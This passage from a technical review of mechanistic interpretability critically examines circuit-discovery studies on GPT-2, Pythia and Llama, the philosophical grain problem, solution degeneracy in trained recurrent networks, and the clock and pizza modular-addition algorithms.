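Each $w$ is a fixed weight. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second rewards using few edges. The third rewards subgraphs whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. In the last term, $E$ is the set of all edges, $l_e$ is an adjustable score for edge $e$, and $\sigma$ converts that score into a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the search favors keeping the edge. The penalty therefore grows as the search favors edges that belong to $R$.

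| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| IOI accuracy of the subgraph alone | 100% | 100% |
| IOI accuracy of the rest of the model | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here is how often the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. The two subgraphs share 96 of the $1{,}158 + 1{,}289 - 96 = 2{,}351$ edges in their union, an overlap of $96/2{,}351 = 4.1\%$.

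This overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. The percentages in the table imply that the graph has roughly 32,500 edges, so two random selections of these sizes would share $1{,}158 \times 1{,}289 / 32{,}500 \approx 46$ edges. The penalty also has a large effect, since two searches that differed only in their random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. The subgraphs differ more in their connections than in their components, because their nodes overlap by 64.2%.

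They got similar results on eight other tests of grammar and code, with overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0%. Even without a penalty, ACDC returned different circuits when the team changed only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer, and EAP did so when they changed only the names in the prompts.

The team then ran the penalized search 20 times on IOI. The subgraphs averaged 928.5 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they covered 7,382 edges, nearly a quarter of the graph, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues take this shrinking intersection as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core. But adding subgraphs can never enlarge an intersection, and 20 random sets of edges this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The 11 shared edges also scored over 90% on their own.

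### The three-edge subgraph

Chen and colleagues tested subsets of the 11 edges and found three that together could do the task with 86.7% accuracy. These edges connect the input to the first MLP, that MLP to head 10.7, and head 10.7 to the output. This is surprising because head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers. In the intact model, it attends mostly to "Mary" and lowers the score of the right answer.

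The wiring suggests how such a head could favor the right answer in isolation. An attention head's "queries" and "keys" set where it attends, and its "values" set what it copies. In the three-edge subgraph, head 10.7 receives only values, so its queries and keys are the same at every position and it must attend equally to the whole sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the score of every name it attends to will lower "John" more. This deduction still needs a direct test. If it is correct, the subgraph solves IOI by counting names, which is not what head 10.7 does in the intact model.

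When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three edges, their search could not find a subgraph that scored above 80% on IOI. They then split the sentences into two halves, one where the answer is always the first name and one where it is always the second. Searching each half separately, they found accurate subgraphs without any of the three edges, and concluded that no edge is indispensable. But splitting the task makes it easier, because a subgraph can now succeed by always choosing the first name (or always the second) without detecting which name is repeated. The subgraphs for the two halves may therefore perform a different function from one that solves the full task.

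Removing any one edge from the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The edges therefore don't matter only as links in a chain, because the first removal would then do as much damage as the second. An accuracy of 31% is also well below chance, so the damaged model must be biased toward the wrong name.

### An argument from counting

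Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits for one task, which they call the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. They assume that, near the model's normal operation, a subgraph's effect on the logits is the sum of the separate contributions of its edges.

Now consider every subgraph with $s$ edges out of a total of $N$. Sort them into bins so that any two in the same bin differ by at most $\delta$ on every logit. If no single contribution is larger than $B$, and there are $D$ logits to match across all prompts, the number of bins is at most

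$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}.$$

If there are more subgraphs than bins, so that $\binom{N}{s} > K$, at least two subgraphs must share a bin and have nearly the same effect. With enough subgraphs per bin, some pairs that share a bin must also have few edges in common. Differences in the logits do not change the model's answer if each is less than half of the winning token's lead.

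However, the argument shows only that two subgraphs agree with each other, and two useless subgraphs can also share a bin. To conclude that both agree with the full model, Chen and colleagues must separately assume that removing the other edges barely changes the logits.

The counting argument can also fail when there are many prompts. GPT-2 small has roughly $10^{2170}$ subgraphs of the same size as A. Suppose a task has two relevant logits per prompt, and each can fall into 100 bins. Each prompt then multiplies the number of possible combinations of bins by $10^4$, so the combinations outnumber the subgraphs once there are more than about 540 prompts. Different circuits with the same effect may still exist, but the argument no longer guarantees them.

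### Sufficient alone, or used in the intact model?

Backup heads take over after damage. Chen and colleagues say their subgraphs are different because several are already active when the model runs normally. The perfect scores of A and B don't establish this, since they come from runs in which about 96% of the edges carried zeros.

The model's scores after removing each subgraph are more informative. Removing A leaves $1{,}289 - 96 = 1{,}193$ of B's edges (93%), along with about 30,000 edges that belong to neither subgraph. If A and B were independent routes to the answer, the model should still be able to do the task, just as a patient can lose one of two brain systems when either is sufficient. Instead, its accuracy falls to 46.2%. Removing B has almost the same effect, even though 92% of A remains.

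The 96 shared edges may include something that both subgraphs depend on. The three-edge chain is hard to avoid, and the shared edges are concentrated in the early layers, both of which support this. If so, A and B would share a common stage and then continue differently, and removing either subgraph would break both.

Another possibility is that the 30,000 other edges interfere with B. They carry nothing when B runs alone, but when A is missing from the full model, they carry signals from components that have lost part of their normal input, and those signals may overwhelm B's. The search may also contribute to the low score, because its completeness term favors edges whose loss disables the rest of the model. Removing an edge might cause a lot of disruption even if that edge doesn't carry the answer.

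The search may also create a solution instead of finding one the model already uses. IOI requires only a preference between two names, and the search can choose among an enormous number of subgraphs. Setting most inputs to zero can make a component do something it does not do in the intact model, as may have happened with head 10.7.

Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find circuits under two different requirements. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. Chen and colleagues argue that the stricter requirement makes circuits appear stable by keeping edges that the task doesn't need. But the looser requirement may equally be admitting circuits that the model doesn't use, and the overlap figures fit both explanations.

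Méloux and colleagues describe a related dispute over interventions on activations. Makelov and colleagues warned that these interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, giving a false picture of how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation can still be useful if it lets people predict and control the model. Whether a pathway is normally dormant still matters for monitoring, because a monitor reads the activations of the intact model, where a dormant pathway may carry nothing useful.

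Further experiments could separate these possibilities. Researchers could remove A from the model but put back the 96 edges it shares with B. If accuracy recovered, those edges were the bottleneck. They could also keep the model intact and replace only the signals on the unshared edges of A, then of B, then of both, with signals from a sentence in which the names have swapped roles. If the answer changed only when they replaced both sets, that would be good evidence that the model uses A and B as alternative routes. As a control, they could run the same search on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. If the search still found a subgraph that scored nearly 100%, the solution would have to come from the mask, since an untrained model has not learned the task.

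## When do two circuits count as two mechanisms?

Two subgraphs with few edges in common, like the pair Chen and colleagues found for IOI, may still carry out the same steps. Suppose two groups of heads each find an earlier copy of the current word and output the word that followed it. They count as two mechanisms if we describe them by their edges, but as one if we describe them by their algorithm. Philosophers call this the problem of grain and were debating it long before anyone looked for circuits in language models.

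### The grain problem

Philosophers call a higher-level kind multiply realized when different lower-level structures can implement it. A human and an octopus, for instance, may both feel hungry even though their brains are very different. Some philosophers concluded from such cases that neuroscience can reveal little about how the mind works. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale challenged this reasoning in *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999). They argued that multiple realization seems plausible because its defenders compare psychological states coarsely and brain states finely. Human and octopus hunger may also differ if described more finely, and the two brains may match if described more coarsely. Bechtel and Mundale added that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by comparing species and partly by function, so their categories are often coarse enough to apply to more than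 one brain.

Circuit researchers can make the same mistake if they describe a behavior broadly, as "chooses the right name," and its cause very finely, as a list of a thousand edges. They will then find degeneracy almost everywhere.

However, it is not obvious what a matching grain would be. The blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* points out that vision, color vision and trichromatic vision are successively narrower psychological kinds, and asks what the corresponding series would be for the brain. The question also applies to circuits. Going from heads to edges gives smaller parts, but it does not settle which differences between them matter.

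In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro propose a test for whether two things realize the same kind in different ways. The two must belong to the same kind under one classification and to different kinds under a more basic one. Their differences must also affect how they do what they have in common, and must go beyond the ordinary variation among members of a kind. Metapsychology's review of the book gives the example of birds, bats and insects, which evolved wings separately, though it is doubtful whether their wings differ in the relevant way. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review describes a harder case, in which experimenters rewired ferrets so that the auditory cortex processed vision. Polger and Shapiro reject even this case, because the auditory and visual cortex do not work in relevantly different ways after the rewiring.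 By their standard, two groups of attention heads that match and copy words in the same way would be one mechanism.

Defenders of multiple realization reply that some cases pass. Weiskopf (2011), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, compares the physiology of early vision in different species and argues that diverse physical mechanisms converge on common functions at several levels. He denies that these functions are coarse categories invented to make the species look alike. Kenneth Aizawa, another defender, argues in the discussion under *Brain lesions and multiple realization* that even if a function always has the same location, it need not have the same realization there. This has a parallel in language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and others in which a head kept its role in the IOI task but carried different internal signals for different sentence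 templates. Researchers can therefore miss a real difference if they look only at which components are active, or find a false one if they look only at edges.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how much a difference in edges means by keeping the task fixed and varying only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the same five words again, and the correct continuation was the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four bands, based on how often they appear in the Pythia models' training text. Within a band, the most common word was about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. The team used only lowercase words and gave every band the same mix of word lengths. A fifth, control condition drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency.

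They ran ACDC on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, under five conditions. They ran each combination of model and condition three times, with fresh prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits. In the four larger models, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

Most of the variation among the circuits came from repeating the search rather than from differences in word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared more edges than two from different bands, and in the largest model, only 15.4% of the edges found in any condition appeared in all five. These results at first suggested that the circuits were specialized for word frequency, but the average overlap was nearly as high between bands (36.6%) as within a band (38.5%).

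The team then tested what the edges that differed between conditions did. They took the edges common to all five conditions as a core, added the edges found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the edges' own condition. It is 0 if the edges help only in the condition where the search found them, and 1 if they help equally in all conditions. In the largest model, the average gain was 0.756 on the edges' own condition and 0.733 on the others, so the efficiency was 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model, which was already poor at the task. Adding the same number of random edges instead raised accuracy by less than 0.03.

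The common core alone was not enough, reaching only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. But edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The common core also contained most of a known copying mechanism. In this mechanism, one head marks each word with the word before it, and a later "induction" head uses those marks to find what to copy. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the induction pattern were in the core. This overlap is better evidence of a shared algorithm than the accuracy scores, because it identifies the steps the circuits share.

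Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch phantom specialization. They attribute it to spare routes in the model, which let ACDC remove any of several edges without much harm, so a small change in the prompts can affect which one it removes.

They checked this with an interchange intervention that did not use the circuits. They ran the model on a prompt from one band, replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model now produced the second prompt's target. In models above 70 million parameters, this worked at least 94% of the time, and swapping between bands rather than within one changed the rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the model may already have computed the answer. The result shows that the model represents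 the answer in the same form for all bands, but it could still compute that answer differently in each band.

The bands did differ in timing, with predictions of rare words settling 78–90% of the way through the layers and predictions of common words settling 61–72% of the way. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat this as a difference in how one mechanism runs, but someone with a finer standard could count it as a difference in mechanism.

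A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%, and the edges found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

### What the copying study could have missed

Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every output of any component that contributes at least one edge to it. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. The common core's accuracy was higher under source-level evaluation than under edge-level evaluation, by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, because unselected edges account for much of the measured accuracy.

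A negative result is useful only if the method could have found a difference. The small transformers with two cues, described earlier, served as the positive control. Circuits for the same rule had 79% of their edges in common and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had 21% in common, against 14% expected from their sizes alone, and their transfer efficiency was −0.06. The method can therefore detect a clean separation. But the team trained these four-layer models to use two rules, and kept only the six out of ten that learned both and had separable components. Differences would be harder to detect in a large model that only slightly favors one route on some inputs.

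The study also had limited statistical power. Depending on the model, a circuit's advantage on its own band had to be at least 0.013 to 0.026 for the transfer test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The band-specific edges did have an advantage of 0.016 to 0.029, which was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to their ablation method, because the advantage was no longer significant when they replaced the missing signals with zeros or averages.

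That argument is weak for the three largest models. With zeros, their circuits barely worked, leaving little to compare. With averages, the estimated advantage rose to between 0.05 and 0.07 but was not significant. A small amount of real specialization remains possible. The study also did not test for specialization at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

The results do not establish degeneracy in the model itself, and Bayat Makou and colleagues do not claim that they do. A search can return different circuits because it is unstable, or because many small subgraphs fit the same computation. The researchers would have to ablate several circuits selectively to show that a model has independent mechanisms.

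### One circuit with two mechanisms

The opposite error is also possible. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks in one dataset and searched for a single circuit. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model must name the object in one of them. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the performance with the whole circuit ablated and 1 is the full model's. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

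| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, but the mixed circuit explains both. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the two, but a researcher who did not know about the mixture could easily mistake it for one mechanism.

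This also limits what successful transfer can show. Suppose a model uses mechanism P on some prompts and Q on others, in the same proportions for rare and common words. The circuit found in each frequency band would then contain both P and Q, and would transfer to every other band. The Pythia results suggest that word frequency does not determine how the model copies, but they do not rule out two copying mechanisms that both operate in every band.

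Rai and colleagues looked for different mechanisms within one task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant. They then tested each circuit on related variants of the same task, comparing 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

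| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplied 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Sequence completion is the closest task to the one in the Pythia study, and all nine sequence completion pairs transferred both ways, so the two studies' results agree where they overlap. The failures came from changes larger than a shift in word frequency, such as adding a person to the sentence or asking about a different box.

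Some of these differences were gradual. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighboring positions shared 60–76% of their edges, and the overlap fell steadily with distance, to 41% between the first and eighth. It would be hard to say where along the list one mechanism stops and another begins.

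### Why one-way transfer is ambiguous

Rai and colleagues offer two possible explanations for one-way transfer. The mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, or the two may be distinct but partly overlap. One of their addition examples seems to fit the first explanation. A circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the reverse did not hold. Adding three numbers plausibly takes the same steps as adding two, plus more.

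The transfer results alone cannot show whether the extra component in a circuit is a further step or an alternative mechanism. Suppose that variant 1 needs step P followed by step Q, while variant 2 needs only P. The circuit for variant 1 will work on variant 2, but the circuit for variant 2 will lack Q and fail on variant 1. Now suppose instead that P and Q are alternative mechanisms, and that some prompts in variant 1 use P and the others use Q, while all prompts in variant 2 use P. The pattern of transfer is the same, but variant 1 now has two mechanisms. Ablating P would help to distinguish the cases. If P is a necessary step, the model should fail on all of variant 1. If P is an alternative, the model should fail only on the prompts that use it, or on none of them if Q can take over.

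A difference in circuit size can also produce one-way transfer. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the other circuits' edges. In the agreement task, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Rai and colleagues gave every circuit 5% of the model's edges, but one variant may still need more edges than another.

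The seven pairs in which transfer failed in both directions are the paper's strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Their circuits also had the lowest median overlap, at 45%. The median was 55% for pairs with one-way transfer and 54% for pairs with two-way transfer, so overlap did not distinguish between those two groups. Even failure in both directions shows only that the variants depend on different edges, because the model could be running the same algorithm in two places.

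Rai and colleagues also tried to separate mechanisms without knowing which prompt belonged to which variant. They estimated how much each edge mattered for each prompt, grouped prompts with similar patterns, and found a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs, the grouping mostly separated the variants. In four of those pairs, different circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two pairs under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. They present the groups as hypotheses to test.

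### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a formal definition of when two circuits carry out the same algorithm. They call a simplified description of a circuit's steps an interpretation, provided that it predicts the circuit's output to within a set error. An implementation is any circuit that fits the description. Two interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. For cases that are only close, they define a distance:

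$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) = d_H\big(\text{Impl}(A_1),\, \text{Impl}(A_2)\big).$$

$\text{Impl}(A)$ is the set of all implementations of $A$, and $d_H$ is the Hausdorff distance. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other.

Under this definition, whether two circuits share a mechanism depends on how much detail the interpretation keeps. If the interpretation is just the circuit itself, with nothing simplified, it has only one implementation, so that circuit is equivalent to no other. If the interpretation specifies only which output goes with each input, and nothing limits how its parts may correspond to the circuit's parts, every circuit for the task is an implementation, so all of them are equivalent. Someone has to choose a level of detail between these extremes before the question has an answer.

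No one can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called congruity. They first make altered versions of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. In each of $n$ rounds, they check for both models whether the activations are closer to those of the model's own altered version or to those of the other model. "Closer" means that a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other with less error. If the model's own version is closer in $s$ of the $2n$ comparisons, then

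$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the models share an algorithm, their own versions should be closer about half the time, so $s \approx n$ and the score is near 1. If their own versions are always closer, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0.

They first tried this on six programs they had written to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. The team converted each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. Models with the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Whether two sorting programs count as the same mechanism therefore depends on the chosen threshold.

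On IOI, the average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But models in a family also have similar training data and architecture, which could by themselves make their activations similar. The method also requires identifying a circuit first, to determine which components are safe to change. If that circuit is wrong, the altered versions may no longer use the original algorithm.

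### Ranking the tests

The table lists the main tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Result that suggests two mechanisms | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Structural overlap | The circuits have few edges in common | The search is unstable, or many subgraphs fit one algorithm |
| Overlap compared with repeated searches | Circuits differ more between conditions than within one | The prompts affect the search but not the computation |
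| Transfer | Each circuit fails on the other's prompts | The same algorithm runs in different components, or the circuits lack supporting edges |
| Interchange | Swapping internal states between conditions breaks the behavior | The same computation stores its result in a different form |
| Selective intervention | Disabling one group of components impairs only one condition, and disabling another group impairs only the other | The same algorithm runs in two places |

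Structural overlap is the weakest evidence because it doesn't measure what the edges do. Transfer does, but in a model with most of its connections disabled. Interchange and selective intervention act on an otherwise intact model, so they are better evidence of what it normally uses. Selective intervention is the strongest because it can produce a double dissociation. For example, when Bayat Makou and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layers 1–3 of their two-cue transformers, they impaired copying but not the memorized rule. Ablating the MLPs in those layers impaired the memorized rule but not copying.

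To show degeneracy on a single input, a researcher also has to disable both groups at once, as in the lesion table for two brain systems. To find out whether the groups run different algorithms, the researcher has to go further and work out their steps or find conditions under which their outputs differ.

### Why a probe may fail to transfer

A probe is much easier to transfer than a circuit, because the researcher can train it on one dataset and score it on another. But a probe can learn anything that separates the examples in its training data, including features unrelated to the mechanism.

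Suppose that a model's activation on a statement is

$$x = y\,m + 2c\,d,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a false statement and −1 for a true one, $c$ is 1 for a long statement and −1 for a short one, and $m$ and $d$ are directions of length 1 at right angles. The model always represents falsehood along $m$. If every false statement in the training data is long and every true one is short, then $c = y$, and the difference between the average activations points along $m + 2d$. A probe that uses this direction gives each statement the score

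$$(m + 2d) \cdot x = y + 4c.$$

On the training data, the probe scores false statements 5 and true ones −5, so its AUROC is 1. In a dataset where half of the false statements and half of the true ones are long, false statements score 5 if long and −3 if short, and true ones score 3 if long and −5 if short. A random false statement then outranks a random true one three times out of four, so the AUROC falls to 0.75. If all the false statements are short and all the true ones are long, the AUROC falls to 0, even though the model represents falsehood exactly as before.

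The same problem can make a probe transfer between datasets for the wrong reason. If false statements are longer than true ones in both datasets, a probe that detects only length will work on both.

Researchers can reduce this risk by matching the datasets for length, topic and format, as Bayat Makou and colleagues matched the words in their bands for length and capitalization. They should also train a separate probe on the second dataset, because if that probe fails too, the property may be hard to read there. A probe trained on both datasets can show that one direction separates the examples in each, but that direction may be the sum of two unrelated signals, as the circuit for addition and entity binding combined two mechanisms.

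An intervention is more informative than testing whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another. The researcher finds a direction using matched examples from the first dataset, removes it from the model's activations on the second, and checks whether the behavior changes. If it does, and removing random directions has no such effect, the behavior depends on at least some of the same signal in both datasets, even if the probe transferred poorly.

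## Do separately trained networks perform the same task in the same way?

Prinz and colleagues could compare millions of lobster circuits because they simulated them. Researchers can do something similar by training many neural networks on one task, starting each from different random weights. If the trained networks turn out alike, a mechanism found in one probably exists in the others; otherwise, researchers have to investigate each network separately.

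### Solution degeneracy in 3,400 recurrent networks

The largest such comparison used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state $h$ from each step to the next:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, and training sets the weights $W_h$, $W_x$ and $b$. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 of these networks on four tasks. The networks had to remember the latest signal on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate a sine wave of a given frequency, or track a position from speed and direction.

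Training stopped shortly after a network reached a set error, so networks with the same task performed about equally well. The team then measured how much they differed, which they call solution degeneracy, at three levels. For behavior, they doubled the delay or the length of the trial and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule $A$ that predicts how its activity changes from one step to the next, and compared the rules. For weights, they compared the matrices $W_h$. The two distances are

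$$d_{\text{dynamics}} = \min_{C} \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert_F, \qquad d_{\text{weights}} = \min_{P} \lVert W_1 - P^{\top} W_2 P \rVert_F.$$

$C$ can be any rotation or reflection, $P$ can be any reordering of the neurons, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In a later post with the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) summarize how four factors changed the differences between networks:

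| Factor increased | Differences in behavior | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Smaller | Smaller | Larger |
| Feature learning | Larger | Smaller | Larger |
| Network size | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Regularization | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

The team made tasks more complex by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. They expected the dynamics to converge because fewer solutions can meet stricter demands, which Cao and Yamins had called the contravariance principle. Feature learning is the degree to which a network reshapes its internal representations instead of relying on its random initial ones. More feature learning moves the weights further from their starting point, which may be why the weights of separately trained networks end up further apart. Its effect on behavior is less certain. One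 sentence in the post describes behavior as converging, but the figure and the explanation beside it show behavior diverging, perhaps because the networks overfit the training task.

The team held feature learning constant when testing the effect of network size, because widening a network normally weakens feature learning. Regularization here means penalties that push weights toward zero or confine activity to a few dominant patterns.

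The weight distance also includes some differences that do not affect the mechanism. For example, reversing the sign of a neuron's activity, along with its bias and its connections to everything else, changes the weight distance but not the dynamics distance.

The effect of size is compatible with the finding by Méloux and colleagues that wider networks contain more valid circuits. They counted circuits inside each network, while Huang and colleagues compared one network with another. Two wide networks could resemble each other closely and each contain many circuits.

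An average distance also can't show whether the networks form a few distinct groups or vary continuously. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found a handful of network types for each task, partly by testing how the networks extrapolated beyond their training data. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, one population of neurons usually stayed fairly independent of the rest across training runs, but the networks switched between rhythms either by changing amplitudes or through interference between phases, depending on their starting weights.

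If ordinary training runs all reach the same solution, that shows which solution training favors, but others may exist and work as well or better. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalizes each for activity that is linearly predictable from the activity of earlier networks. Standard solutions often hold information in a stable state, but the new networks tended to hold it in activity that kept changing. Some of them outperformed the standard solutions under difficult new conditions.

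### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute over whether networks share an algorithm concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, $10 + 3 = 1$. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a 59-hour clock, and concluded in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the transformers used at least two algorithms.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. With 12 hours, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, adds the angles to get 390°. This is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network does not handle angles directly, but can multiply the coordinates of the two points, $(0.5, -0.87)$ and $(0, 1)$:

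$$\cos(a+b) = 0.5 \times 0 - (-0.87) \times 1 = 0.87, \qquad \sin(a+b) = 0.5 \times 1 + (-0.87) \times 0 = 0.5.$$

The result, $(0.87, 0.5)$, is the point at 30°.

The pizza algorithm instead averages the two points, which gives $(0.25, 0.07)$, a point inside the circle at an angle of 15°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the center, at either 15° or 195°, and doubling either angle gives 30°. The region around each line forms two opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units, so it never has to multiply its inputs.

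Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $c$ is a possible answer, $p$ is the number of hours and $w = 2\pi k/p$, where the whole number $k$ sets the spacing of neighboring numbers on the circle. The two algorithms score each answer as follows:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

Both give the right answer the highest score, except that the pizza score also depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$. On the 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, the scores for the right answer are:

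| Sum | Clock | Angle of midpoint | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 3 + 9 = 0 | 1 | None (at the center) | 0 |

Any two numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the center, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish one such pair from another. A network can work around this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that two numbers far apart on one circle may be close together on another.

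Zhong and colleagues compared a network that could learn where to attend with one whose attention was fixed and uniform. The complete networks were equally accurate. When each was left with only one circle, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts, while the learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on distance. With three circles, the fixed-attention network reached 91.4% accuracy and the learned-attention network reached 100%. Degenerate systems often behave this way, performing equally well when intact but failing differently when damaged.

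They also gradually varied the strength of learned attention and found a fairly sharp transition from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study.

### One algorithm, two shapes

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are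 close together on its circle, and the right answer is the number that appears in every group's set. The number of circles needed grows only logarithmically with the number of hours.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the supposed clock networks mostly do not use the clock algorithm. Before its ReLU, a typical first-layer neuron computes approximately

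$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R).$$

If $\phi_L = \phi_R$ in every neuron of a group, the group represents each pair of numbers as a point on a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases vary independently, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates of $a$ to those of $b$ maps the torus onto the disc.

The team trained 703 networks of each of four designs. The phases were usually close to equal in networks with either fixed or learned attention. A clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published also contained the disc. The torus appeared in a design that had no attention and received the two numbers side by side.

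In their results, the two attention designs still differed strongly on gradient symmetricity, one of the two measures that Zhong and colleagues used to tell clocks from pizzas. Networks with learned attention varied widely, and a few of their neurons responded directly to the sum $a + b$, as a clock would require. The comparison is also between typical networks of each design, so an occasional network may still be closer to a clock.

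Because of the grain problem, the level of detail we choose affects which networks we group together as well as how many mechanisms we count. Zhong and colleagues put networks with fixed attention and networks with learned attention in separate groups. If we compare the shape of the first layer instead, those two go together and the design without attention is the exception. All three go together if we compare only the abstract algorithm.

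### Four tasks in three language models

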